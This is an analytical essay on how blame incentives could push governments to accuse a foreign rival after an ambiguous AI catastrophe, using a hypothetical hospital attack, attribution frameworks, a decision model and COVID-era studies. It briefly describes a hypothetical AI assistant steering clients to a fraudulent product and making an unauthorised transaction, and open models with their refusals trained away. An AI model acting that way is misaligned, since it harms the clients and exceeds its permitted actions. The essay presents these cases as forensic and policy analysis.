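# How domestic blame incentives would shape responses to an ambiguous AI catastrophe

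## What makes responsibility for an AI catastrophe unclear?

An ambiguous AI catastrophe is serious harm in which artificial intelligence played a part and to which governments must respond before anyone has publicly established who was responsible. People may have died, or a power grid or payment system may have failed, and the facts about who did it may take days or years to emerge, if they ever do. Leaders have to explain the disaster in the meantime, and one explanation available to them is foreign blame, a public claim by officials, politicians or companies that a foreign state, or firms it answers for, caused or allowed the harm. Audiences in the United States and China would be receptive to such a claim about the other country, since the two build most of the leading AI models and distrust each other's. The claim could also lead to retaliation against a country that had nothing to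 do with the event.

In a hypothetical case, the computers of an American hospital network stop working one night. Surgeons postpone operations, ambulances go to other towns, and several patients die. By morning, engineers have found the files of an AI model on a hospital server, along with a program that let the model issue commands without a person typing them. The files match a model that a Chinese company had put online for anyone to download, but nobody knows who was running that copy.

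The hospital model is an open-weights model, which means its developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can run or alter it. Developers of frontier systems, the most capable AI systems of their time, usually run the systems themselves and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can record what each customer asked and what the system did. The company behind the hospital model has no such record because the copy ran on somebody else's hardware.

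"Who did it?" runs together at least six questions about the hospitals.

| Question | What the engineers know by morning | Who could say more |
|---|---|---|
| Which model acted? | Probably the Chinese one, though another model may have directed it | The hospital's engineers |
| Who built it? | The Chinese company, if the files are what they seem | The company, or anyone who can compare the parameters |
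| Who altered it? | Nothing; someone may have trained away its refusals | Whoever did it, or the site that hosted the altered copy |
| Who ran it (the operator)? | Nothing | Hosting companies, police, intelligence agencies |
| Who ordered or tolerated that? | Nothing | The operator and any superiors |
| Whose defences failed? | The hospital network's, perhaps also a software supplier's | The hospital, its suppliers, its regulator |

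A headline about Chinese AI in the hospitals would be accurate about the model and its maker, but many readers would also take it to mean that the order came from China.

Lawyers and record-keepers also have trouble assigning these roles. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system from its deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) sorted 9,001 AI incidents on that basis. In one incident, hackers exploited a Meta AI system, and the AI Incident Database, a public register, listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. The paper set such labels aside and used the Act's definitions, under which a person who uses a system privately is not a deployer. For AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggered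 the action or the deploying organisation should answer for it. Responsibility spreads further when agents trigger each other.

The faults also differ in kind. Whoever pointed the model at the hospitals caused the harm by setting it in motion. The company that published the model and anyone who stripped out its safeguards enabled the harm by supplying something that made it possible or easier. Others failed to prevent the harm if they had the duty or power to stop it and did not. That may be true of a hospital board that put off its security updates, or a government that knew about a criminal gang and left it alone. Someone who says "their model did this" is describing enabling as if it were causing.

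The way people ordinarily judge causality may make that shift easier. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged an AI system's developer highly causal even though it was far back in the sequence of events. When the developer was included, they assigned less causal responsibility to the human user, but not to the AI. None of the main findings concerns nationality, but in the hospital case the developer is the only named outside party, and it is foreign.

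### Three levels of attribution

Attribution is the work of establishing which system acted, who ran it and who ordered or permitted it. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, divide that work, for cyber weapons that act without a person approving each step, into the levels of a Tripartite Attribution Framework:

- **Technical:** forensic evidence establishes that a system under a given state's effective control carried out the operation. Reused code, the servers involved and the timing may all count, but several independent signs must converge, since none is enough alone.
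- **Operational:** a record of the deployment identifies the unit or commander that configured the system and switched it on.
- **Command:** the commander who authorised it knew, or should have known, what category of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

The result is a triple, $(A_{tech}, A_{op}, A_{cmd})$, rather than a sum, so a strong entry cannot make up for a blank one.

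Investigators can link a cyberattack to a state without the public learning who authorised it. The NotPetya malware did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries in 2017. A US indictment in October 2020 tied it to six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, partly through reused code and overlapping servers. Malik and colleagues consider the technical attribution resolved, but no public document records who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. There is also a strong technical case that Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, was of American and Israeli origin, but no public document identifies the commander who authorised it. In Volt Typhoon, a campaign of intrusions into American infrastructure, the intruders avoided leaving recognisable traces. The US cybersecurity agency CISA still named China, but nothing public describes the chain of command.

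A companion paper, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), widens the sample to eleven operations. It finds that technical attribution is comparatively strong, while operational accountability, legal consequences and compensation are nearly absent. The comparison makes technical attribution look stronger than it is, because the paper includes only operations already attributed to a state.

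In the hospital case, the evidence does not establish responsibility even at the technical level. Whoever downloads a publicly available model controls their copy, so the maker's nationality reveals very little about who ran it. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, calls even a trail back to a government's own network "usually insufficient evidence", as Malik and colleagues note.

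Suppose investigators then found that the operator was a group of hackers in Shanghai. China would be legally responsible if they were a military unit on duty, because a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs. If they were private hackers, China would be responsible only if it had directed or controlled them, which is a strict test. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that financing, organising and equipping a force, selecting its targets and planning its operation were not enough. An intercepted government order to attack American hospitals would show the government's intent, but not whether it was behind this attack.

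The framework covers operations by states, but an AI catastrophe may have no one at the command level. A student may have run the model as a prank, or a company may have given it a harmless task that went wrong. From outside, such cases look much like ones in which the commander is hidden.

### What time can settle, and what it cannot

Some of the uncertainty fades as investigators read logs, compare code with older attacks and obtain a hosting company's records through the courts. But time helps only if someone saved the relevant evidence early, because some of it soon disappears. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that the traces closest to the event (a model's internal activity and the text in its context when it acted) are the shortest-lived and are seldom saved. If a provider quietly updates its model, investigators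 may no longer be able to reproduce what it did.

Other uncertainty lasts as long as someone withholds the relevant records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the logs and prompts but cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees only the outputs, has to experiment on a substitute model, and is much less confident in its conclusion. The three may disagree even if all are honest. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a similar problem in identifying an agent's operator. Victims see the harm, platforms may detect the abuse and model providers may hold the logs, but none of them has a technical means of linking the agent's behaviour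 to the person behind it.

Open-weights models and frontier systems would probably leave opposite gaps in the evidence. Any competent laboratory can examine the hospital model's parameters, but the operator who has the fullest record of its instructions is in hiding. A frontier system's logs are likely to exist, but the developer that holds them may be the chief suspect. Developers volunteer little information about incidents. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings with the US securities regulator, the companies reported fewer than 2%. Those filings exist to inform investors, so the figure is only weak evidence of how a firm would behave after a mass-casualty event.

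Governments also withhold evidence. The attribution of the 2014 Sony Pictures attack to North Korea reportedly drew on monitoring equipment in place before the attack (Lin, 2016, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*). An agency that publicly describes such a source may lose access to it.

Some disputes about responsibility would continue even if every fact were disclosed. Lin imagines an attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco in which all the facts are known. The traffic came from the computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, which an intruder had taken over through a machine in Greece. George, the man at the keyboard in Greece, is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. Two weeks earlier, the head of that group had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service. The friend mentioned having problems with some activity at the San Francisco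 facility, but neither of them talked about hacking. In Lin's view, even though George is known to have carried out the attack, there is a plausible case for holding Greece, China, the crime group or Russia responsible, and without broad political agreement on the rules, choosing among them is a matter of policy and political judgement.

In the hospital case, too, everyone could agree on the facts and still disagree about whom to punish. The model might be Chinese, the operator a Romanian teenager, the rented server in Ohio, and the hospital's software three years out of date. A leader who claimed that the Chinese army ran the model might be refuted by a log file, so it would be safer to claim that China let the attack happen, which hardly any evidence could refute.

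### Blame and its avoidance

Political blame is the damage an officeholder suffers when the public connects them with a harm, whether or not they caused it. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit for popular actions, because voters react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. The resulting strategies include keeping a dangerous matter off the agenda, passing the buck, finding a scapegoat and jumping on the bandwagon. After a catastrophe, the matter is already on the agenda, so passing the buck and scapegoating become more attractive. A foreign rival would seem a suitable scapegoat, since it has no votes in the country and few people there will defend it. However, Miller and Reeves found in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* that executives in a crisis do better with the public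 by accepting responsibility than by deflecting blame, because citizens then think more highly of their leadership. The two findings are compatible if politicians deflect blame even when doing so hurts them.

### Three scenarios and the first days

How tempted a government is to blame foreigners will probably depend on what happened. In one scenario, a larger version of the hospital case, investigators trace serious harm to a foreign open-weights model. The developer and its nationality are known, but the operator could be anyone, including a citizen of the injured country.

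An AI-enabled cyberattack could cripple essential services and leave evidence pointing to several states and criminal groups. A foreign government may have ordered it, so a hasty accusation could still turn out to be right.

In the last scenario, a domestic frontier system causes the harm while its own developer is running it. The developer and the officials who oversaw it then have the most to lose if the facts come out, and they could blame a foreign hacker or saboteur instead.

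In all of these scenarios, officials must speak before investigators have findings to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents, which are measured in days. The EU's AI Act allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. California gives frontier developers fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's rule suits the domestic scenario fairly well, since it covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. It would help little in the hospital scenario, because the attacker will not file a report and the model's developer may learn of the attack from the news.

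Even when an authority receives a report on time, it learns that something has happened, but not who did it. Sidhu and colleagues add that no single organisation can see all the signs of harm, because those signs are spread across developers, cloud companies and the businesses that build on a model. A governor or president who speaks to the press on the first evening will have only a small part of this information, probably the name of the model. The hospital's engineers are best placed to save the short-lived evidence, but they will be spending those same hours getting the wards running again, and wiping and reinstalling an infected server can destroy the evidence on it.

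## When does a leader gain by blaming a foreign rival before the facts are known?

On the first evening after a catastrophe like the one at the hospitals, a president can tell reporters that China did it or that investigators are still working. A small model illustrates what the choice depends on, though nobody has measured the quantities in it and the numbers are arbitrary.

Waiting scores zero. Whether accusing scores higher depends on five quantities:

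- $G$ is the political gain from accusing the rival now.
- $E$ is the cost of the retaliation and lost cooperation that follow, whether the charge is true or false.
- $p$ is the chance that the rival is responsible.
- $r$ is the exposure probability, the chance that someone publicly shows a false accusation to be false while the accuser still has to answer for it.
- $L$ is the accuser's loss if that happens.

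Exposure is a danger only if the accusation is false. The expected loss is therefore $L$ multiplied by $(1-p)$, the chance that the rival is innocent, and by $r$. The leader accuses if

$$G > E + (1-p) \times r \times L$$

Suppose $G = 10$, $E = 3$, $p = 0.3$ and $L = 30$, so the rival is probably innocent and the loss from exposure is three times the gain from accusing. If $r = 0.2$, the right-hand side is 3 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 30 = 7.2, which is less than 10, so the leader accuses. If $r = 0.7$, it is 17.7 and the leader waits. The threshold between accusing and waiting is $r = 1/3$, or in general $(G-E)/((1-p)L)$, as long as that value lies between 0 and 1.

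| Situation (always with E = 3, L = 30) | G | p | r | Cost of accusing | The leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak investigation | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.2 | accuses |
| Strong investigation | 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 17.7 | waits |
| Rival probably guilty, exposure of a false charge certain | 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 9.0 | accuses |
| Weak investigation, but the leader has something else to say | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.2 | waits |
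| Rival probably guilty, strong investigation, something else to say | 6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.2 | waits |

At $p = 0.8$, the leader would accuse the rival whatever the probability of exposure, because the loss from accusing never exceeds 9. One in five such accusations would be false, and the prospect of a thorough investigation would not prevent those false accusations. With these numbers, investigation stops being a deterrent once $p$ passes about 0.77.

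The result also depends on $L$, the leader's loss from exposure. If $L$ were less than 10, even a leader who thought the rival only 30% likely to be guilty would make the accusation, knowing that exposure was certain. Nobody knows how large $L$ would be after an AI catastrophe. Supporters may forgive a leader who was wrong about a country they dislike, and a president in a final term doesn't face another election.

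Lowering $G$, like raising $r$, makes waiting more attractive. Part of the gain from accusing on the first evening is relief from having nothing to say. A pre-agreed investigation, whose trigger, members, access to evidence and publication rules governments have settled before any disaster, would let the president announce who is investigating, what they can see and when they will report. Suppose that $G$ then falls to 6. Waiting is now better even at $r = 0.2$, because the loss from accusing is still 7.2. The value of $r$ above which waiting is better drops from 1/3 to 1/7. A confident leader, with $p = 0.8$, would now also do better to wait if the exposure probability is above one half.

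Setting a date for the first findings also helps because a leader who waits can still accuse later. If the facts will be public within a month, and a justified accusation would be worth as much then as now, waiting is worth 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 2.1 instead of zero. The switch point then falls from 1/3 to about 0.23. A leader who expects the facts never to come out doesn't have this reason to wait.

### Choosing a charge that nobody can disprove

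Leaders choose how to word an accusation as well as when to make it, and the charge that China let the attack happen is much harder to refute than the charge that its army was behind it.

Suppose the looser charge, that China let it happen, brings in half as much as the charge against the army, so that $G = 5$, but has an exposure probability of 0.05. Its expected loss is 3 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 30 = 4.05, which leaves a net gain of 0.95. The charge against the army has a net gain of $7 - 21r$, where $r$ is the chance that investigators refute it in time. A leader who can pick either will accuse the army if $r$ is below about 29%, and will say that China let it happen if $r$ is higher. Better investigation therefore changes the accusation but doesn't prevent one, because the leader still gains from the looser charge.

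Lowering $G$ makes both charges less attractive. If having something else to say cuts each gain by two-fifths, the leader gains 3 from the looser charge but loses 4.05, and comes out ahead from the charge against the army only if $r$ is below 1/7. So an inquiry that gives the leader something to announce may do more to prevent vague accusations than one that is only good at establishing facts.

Leaders will therefore prefer to accuse a rival of allowing the catastrophe, rather than causing it, wherever they expect investigators to report in time to expose a false charge. They may go further and only ask questions, such as "What is Beijing hiding?", which make no claim that anyone could prove false. The weaker accusation may also be fair, since governments sometimes tolerate criminals who attack other countries. But the public learns very little from a charge that would sound equally plausible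 whatever had happened.

*Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) makes a related argument. A leader panders by choosing a popular policy despite having information that it is wrong. In the paper's theory, an executive who wants re-election knows more than the voters about which policy would serve them, and the voters may or may not learn the results before they vote. Voters give the benefit of the doubt to a policy they already favour but need evidence that an unpopular one works. A Stanford Graduate School of Business feature on Shotts's research (2011) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof". If voters are unlikely to learn the results before the election, the executive has a better chance of re-election with the popular policy, even when it is probably wrong.

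In that theory, the chance that voters learn the truth before the election plays the same role as $r$ does here. It is probably lower for an accusation than for most policies. People may notice for themselves that a tax or a war has gone badly, but a false claim about who ran an AI model doesn't affect their daily lives, so they will learn that it was false only if someone investigates and publishes the findings. Under some conditions in the theory, an executive can improve the chance of re-election by choosing an unpopular policy that is right. A president who expected investigators to clear China within weeks might likewise gain by resisting calls to accuse it.

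According to *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*, Newswise's summary of a later paper by Canes-Wrone and Shotts (2004), American presidents follow public opinion most closely as re-election approaches. Those whose approval is well above or below average are the most willing to take unpopular positions. If foreign blame follows the same pattern, a president with average approval and an election close ahead should be the most tempted to blame a rival. An approaching election also lowers $r$, because an inquiry that takes a year will not finish before a vote three months away.

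### How much does blaming a rival bring in?

Pandering makes sense only if the accusation is popular, as accusing China over COVID-19 was in 2020. Pew Research Center (2020) reported in July that 73% of American adults had an unfavourable view of China, up 26 percentage points since 2018, and that 78% placed a great deal or a fair amount of the blame for the global spread of the virus on the Chinese government's initial handling of the outbreak in Wuhan. But a voter who blamed Beijing for the outbreak could also blame Washington for the shortage of tests.

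Republican strategists tried to use the first belief to displace the second. In April 2020 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, sent campaigns a 57-page memo, *Corona Big Book* (2020). *‘Don’t defend Trump – attack China’* (Isenstadt, 2020) made it public a week after its date. The memo included an answer to the question "Isn't this Trump's fault?", with a note to candidates that read "don't defend Trump, other than the China Travel Ban -- attack China". Candidates were to call their opponents soft on China and promise to push for sanctions.

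The memo's choice of charges fits the model fairly well. Its opening summary for candidates accuses China of causing the pandemic by covering it up, lying and hoarding medical equipment. The summary omits the claim that a Chinese laboratory accidentally released the virus, which appears in the supporting material, first as "likely" and later without qualification. The cover-up charge was safer because it drew on news reports that Chinese authorities had punished doctors for warning colleagues, and no discovery about the virus's origin could make those reports untrue. The laboratory claim depended on evidence in Wuhan, and a later World Health Organization mission failed to settle it. The memo does not explain its ordering, so its writers may have had other reasons. They also stretched the cover-up charge by having candidates say that the Chinese Communist Party "caused this pandemic", when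 hiding an outbreak is a failure to contain it.

The Week's *Trump campaign slams Senate GOP for memo advising candidates 'don't defend Trump'* reports that President Trump's campaign angrily warned that Republicans who failed to defend his handling of the virus would suffer for it. The memo came from the consulting firm of the strategist Brett O'Donnell. A Senate candidate could attack China and still let Trump take the blame at home, but Trump needed the attack to shift blame away from the White House.

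*When blame avoidance backfires* (Porumbescu, Moynihan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether calling COVID-19 the "Chinese virus", as Trump had been doing since March 2020, changed whom Americans blamed for its spread. In late June 2020, 1,439 Americans read a short text about testing for the virus. Some versions used Trump's phrase and others used "COVID-19". Each of these versions also gave either the percentage of people seeking a test who could get one or the percentage who could not. A separate baseline group read a text with neither the phrase nor any figures. Participants then rated how responsible various politicians and institutions were for the spread of the virus in the United States, and wrote in their own words who had done a bad job.

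The phrase "Chinese virus" did not increase the blame that participants assigned to the Chinese government, but it made them slightly more likely to name Chinese residents as the ethnic group most responsible for the spread in the United States. Participants who had read the phrase also mentioned Trump more often in their written answers, an effect driven by conservatives. One conservative wrote that Trump "has set a poor example", according to the researchers' summary for general readers on the site Good Authority.

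*Motivated Reasoning and Blame* (Porumbescu, Moynihan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, shows how divided opinion already was before anyone read the phrase in the experiment. On a scale from 0 to 10, conservatives in the baseline group rated the Chinese government's responsibility at 7.8 and Trump's at 4.1. Everyone else in the group rated them at 5.8 and 7.3. Asked which ethnic group was most responsible, 62% of the conservatives chose Chinese Americans, compared with 30% of the others.

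Those figures make the result harder to interpret. By June, most participants must have heard the phrase many times, so it may already have had its full effect on their opinions. The sample came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and does not represent the country. The phrase was also closely associated with Trump, so reading it may simply have reminded people of him. Porumbescu and colleagues raise that possibility and also suggest that conservatives may be especially alert to foreign threats and may have blamed federal officials for failing to keep this one out.

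The second explanation matters more for an AI catastrophe. A president who accuses a foreign power of attacking the hospitals also implies that the government failed to protect them. Even if everyone believed the accusation, the government would still get some of the blame.

In another experiment, reported in *The Impact of Covid-19 on Trump's Electoral Demise*, Neundorf and Pardos-Prado (2021) surveyed a representative US sample of 1,200 people about their voting intentions in the last two weeks before the November 2020 election. One quarter read about the economic collapse, one quarter about the death toll and criticism of the federal response, and one quarter about the spread of the virus from central China and the growth of immigration. The last quarter read nothing. Reading about the economic collapse cut intentions to vote for Trump by 7 to 9 percentage points. The text about deaths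 and the federal response had a large effect only among people aged 55 to 70, cutting his support by as much as 25 points. The text about China and immigration had no significant average effect on his support.

This null result is weaker than it looks. The sample was sized to detect differences of about ten points, so the study could have missed a gain of two or three points, which is enough to decide a close election. The text about China mixed the origin of the virus with immigration and did not accuse the Chinese government of anything. And because the comparison group read nothing about the pandemic, the result may combine two opposite effects of the text, reminding people of a disaster under Trump and giving them a foreigner to blame for it.

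Polls from the same year do not show a reward for attacking China either. Morning Consult's *More Voters Blame Trump for COVID-19 Spread* compared a mid-April survey with one of 1,992 registered voters in late May, after Trump had stepped up the attacks. Blame had shifted from China towards Trump, and by May 35% mostly blamed the Chinese government while 33% mostly blamed the president. Deaths were mounting over those weeks, so the shift might have been larger without the attacks. *Poll: Many Americans blame virus crisis on US government* (Lee, 2020), published by the Associated Press, reported that by October 56% held the US government responsible, more than blamed foreign governments.

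Hostility to China also did not give Trump an advantage over his opponent, Joe Biden. Morning Consult's *As Trump and Biden Spar Over China, Neither Has a Clear Edge* reported another survey from May, in which the share of Republican voters who saw China as an enemy had risen to 47%, from 23% in January. Yet 40% of all voters trusted Biden to manage relations with China and 38% trusted Trump, a difference within the margin of error.

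The evidence from outside the United States is less discouraging for leaders who blame foreign actors. *WHO's to Blame?*, an article on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva by researchers who study how Latin American voters assign responsibility, says that national politicians can blame international actors effectively. Those voters were less exposed to one president's slogan than Americans were in 2020, and voters may more readily blame a foreign body that has real power over their country's policies.

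For the United States during COVID-19, then, the measurable benefit of shifting blame to China was close to zero and perhaps negative. Miller and Reeves's finding that executives do better by accepting responsibility is consistent with this. If a president can gain support by taking charge of the problem, the value of waiting is higher than the zero assumed in the model, and an accusation must bring a larger benefit to be the better choice.

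Presidents may still accuse a rival, because leaders act on the gain they expect, and the memo evidently assumed a good one. Survey experiments usually appear months or years after the decision they concern. Leaders may also benefit in ways these studies did not measure, such as donations, turnout among loyal supporters, or a news cycle in which reporters ask about China instead of about testing.

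The real gain would probably also be larger after an AI catastrophe. The first official accusation would be news, whereas "Chinese virus" was already an old slogan when researchers tested it. Americans watched their government handle the pandemic for months, but they would have less of a record to judge after a one-night attack. However, they could also ask why the hospitals were so easy to attack, which could reduce the gain. Opinion experiments on cyberattacks are closer to this case, but a president could decide to accuse a rival on the first evening just because advisers think it will work.

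### What the model leaves out

Many leaders who accuse a rival will sincerely believe the accusation. The model can represent this as a high $p$, but leaders act on their own estimates, which may be far from what the evidence supports. For example, a president might think China is 80% likely to be responsible when a careful analyst would say 30%. With a strong investigation ($r = 0.7$) and the original gain of 10, the president expects a net gain of 2.8, while the analyst's estimate implies an expected net loss of 7.7. The prospect of an investigation would therefore not deter the president, even though investigators would punish the accusation if it were false. Better advice before the press conference might prevent the accusation, but partisans can be very sure of convenient beliefs, and a president's staff are rarely neutral about the president.

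The model also includes only the leader's political interests. An early accusation that turns out to be true could help other hospitals look for the same intruder or persuade the attacker to stop, so waiting for certainty may let the harm continue.

Legislators, governors and rival candidates can also accuse China while the president waits, and the *Corona Big Book* shows that they would call a silent president "soft on China". Waiting would then score less than zero. If it scored −4, the probability of exposure needed to keep the president quiet would rise from 1/3 to about 0.52. Opposition politicians have less to lose from a false charge, because people don't expect them to have seen the intelligence and foreign governments are less likely to retaliate over a senator's words than a president's.

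Divided government affects the evidence too. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, a paper in *Constitutional Political Economy*, models several politicians who answer to different constituencies, hold private information and deliberate behind closed doors before choosing a policy. Under certain conditions, they have an electoral reason to misrepresent that information so that colleagues will agree to the popular policy. The paper is about legislatures, but if cabinet officials behaved the same way, the evidence against China would already look stronger than it was when it reached the president. Divided government also makes such misrepresentation more likely to be exposed, however, because an agency that disagrees can leak and an opposition-run committee can hold hearings.

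For leaders who want something from the rival, $E$ is large, since an accusation could sink a trade agreement or end arms talks. If $E$ rises from 3 to 9 in the original example, a 5% chance of exposure is enough to make the leader wait. Trump signed an initial trade deal with Xi Jinping's government in January 2020 and publicly praised China's handling of the virus later that month. He attacked Beijing in March, when the virus was spreading in the United States and criticism of the federal response was growing. The model would produce this sequence if $G$ rose above the value of good relations, although Trump also had more information about the virus by then. The case suggests that a leader's interest in a deal may protect a rival from blame only while the disaster is small at home.

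An autocratic government may need someone to blame even though it faces no competitive election. CNA (2020), an American research organisation, judged that the Chinese Communist Party's legitimacy with the Chinese public was at stake in Beijing's account of the pandemic. So $G$ can be large in an autocracy as well. Censorship keeps the exposure probability low at home, so foreign retaliation is the main restraint.

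The *Corona Big Book*, a source hostile to China, records a Chinese example. On March 12, 2020, the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian accused the US Army of releasing the virus at a military sports event in Wuhan. Ten days later, in an interview with the news site Axios, Chinese officials backed away from the claim and called accusations that either side had deliberately released or leaked the virus "crazy". The officials may have been protecting relations with Washington, or the ministry may never have agreed on the claim, but voters did not force the retreat.

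Autocrats can also conceal a disaster, which the model does not include as an option. CNA describes the weeks up to January 19, 2020, as a stage of suppression. If a government controls the news and waits, the public may never hear that there was anything to investigate, and blaming a foreign rival becomes useful only once concealment has failed.

In April 2025, five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, Beijing was still blaming the United States. The State Council Information Office (2025) devoted one of the three parts of a white paper to the "mismanaged response" of the United States. Accusing another country of mismanagement carries little risk, especially when that country's own newspapers and voters have been making the same accusation since 2020.

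## What would happen if the harm were traced to a foreign open-weights model?

Suppose the attack on the hospitals had reached dozens of networks and killed several hundred people, and the files on the servers did come from a Chinese release. The American government would probably identify the Chinese company within days, but might need months to identify the attacker. Investigators would spend those months finding out who altered the model, who hosted the copy and who ran it.

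### Recognising the model

Investigators who have the files can start by comparing their hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's contents. If the hospital file and the published file have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, so this test can't match an altered copy to the original, even if the only alteration was compression to fit a smaller machine.

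An altered copy still resembles its parent. Developers start training from random numbers, so the parameters of two separately trained models don't line up. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, starts from the finished parameters and usually moves them only slightly. If $W$ is a block of the published parameters and $W'$ is the same block in the hospital copy, then

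$$W' = W + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the later training changed. If $\Delta$ is only 2% of the size of $W$, and this holds across billions of parameters, the copy almost certainly descends from the release. An attacker could hide the resemblance by reordering the model's internal units, which scrambles the numbers and leaves the behaviour the same, but investigators can often match the units up again. Very heavy retraining, or blending several models into one, makes the parentage harder to establish.

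The attacker may also have run the model on a rented machine and then wiped the machine, leaving only the commands and messages the model produced. Investigators would then have to give similar tasks to candidate models and see which one's output most resembles what they recovered. This evidence is much weaker, because fine-tuning or a few lines of instructions can change a model's style. A model trained on another model's answers may also pick up that model's habits, and may even give that model's name when asked what it is. An official who announces that "experts have identified the model" could be relying on either kind of evidence.

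### From the model to the attacker

A perfect match identifies the model's ancestor but not how it reached the hospitals. The foreword to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". American companies already do this lawfully. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Thomson Reuters, based in Canada, uses a "substantially retrained" version of Alibaba's Qwen. If a model like these leaked and turned up on the hospital server, its parameters would point to China even though a North American company had trained it last.

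The hosting may not be Chinese either. Hugging Face, where many developers publish their models, is an American company, and it used a Chinese model when it investigated a break-in in July 2026. The hospital could have installed the model for its own purposes before the attacker arrived. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, and AsiaOne adds that a US government website used one from Alibaba to help people search proposed federal regulations. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the delivery company DoorDash told the House committees it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families.

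As Chinese models become more common, finding that an attacker used one becomes weaker evidence of who the attacker was. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that investigators start with a 30% chance that the Chinese state ran the attack, and that Chinese state hackers would choose a Chinese model 80% of the time. If other attackers chose one only 10% of the time, finding one would raise the chance of Chinese state responsibility to 77%. If other attackers chose one 60% of the time, it would raise the chance to 36%. In the earlier model of the leader's choice, investigation stopped being a deterrent at about 77%. A president whose advisers still thought Chinese models were rare could therefore confidently accuse Beijing on very weak evidence.

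Even the 80% may be too high. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a China-linked operation had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to automate large intrusions.

### When does a state answer for a company's release?

The usual starting point is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. International courts treat many of them as established law, although they are not a treaty. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes. The slogan "their model, their fault" conflates two acts, publishing the model and attacking the hospitals, and a state is responsible for either one only if that act meets both conditions.

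| Article | When private conduct counts as the state's | Publishing the model | Attacking the hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The law gives the person or company governmental authority, and they are using it | No, since selling or giving away software is ordinary business | Only if the operator had legal powers to act for the state, as some contractors do |
| 8 | The person acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Only if officials ordered or controlled this release | Only if officials directed or controlled the operator |
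| 11 | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | Only if Beijing claimed the release as its own act | Only if Beijing claimed the attack as its own |

The House chairs' evidence bears mainly on Article 8. They write that China's cabinet, the State Council, directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help sustain the leading developers. One annex of their report concerns the developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Even if all of this is true, a release may not be the state's act. The Commission's commentary on Article 8 treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state in its ordinary business. A policy of encouraging open models is also far less specific than an instruction to publish one.

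If investigators did find such an instruction, the law would treat China as the model's publisher. But no treaty forbids publishing a model's parameters, which American companies, including Nvidia, also do, and whoever carried out the attack would still be responsible for it.

Article 11 covers cases like the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice found that the militants had not acted for the state at first, but that the Iranian government adopted the occupation by approving it and keeping the hostages. National pride in a successful AI company falls well short of such adoption, as does a promise by the Chinese embassy in Washington, quoted by AsiaOne, to "safeguard Chinese businesses' lawful rights and interests".

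A charge of carelessness is more promising. The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. Under this duty of due diligence, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to injure another state, and must take reasonable steps to prevent it. The duty suits an ambiguous catastrophe because the injured state doesn't have to identify the culprit.

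But the Albanian government knew about particular mines in a particular channel, whereas the Chinese government would know only that someone somewhere might misuse a model that millions of people could download. If the attacker rented a server in Ohio, the attack wouldn't have come from Chinese territory. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is legally binding in cyberspace, and in 2015 a UN group of government experts listed a version of it among voluntary norms.

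The case would be stronger if Chinese officials had reviewed the model before its release, seen tests showing that it could disable hospital networks, and let the company publish it. The House chairs note reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A government that approves each release would find it harder to deny that it knew what a model could do and could have blocked it, which gives it a reason to avoid examining models closely.

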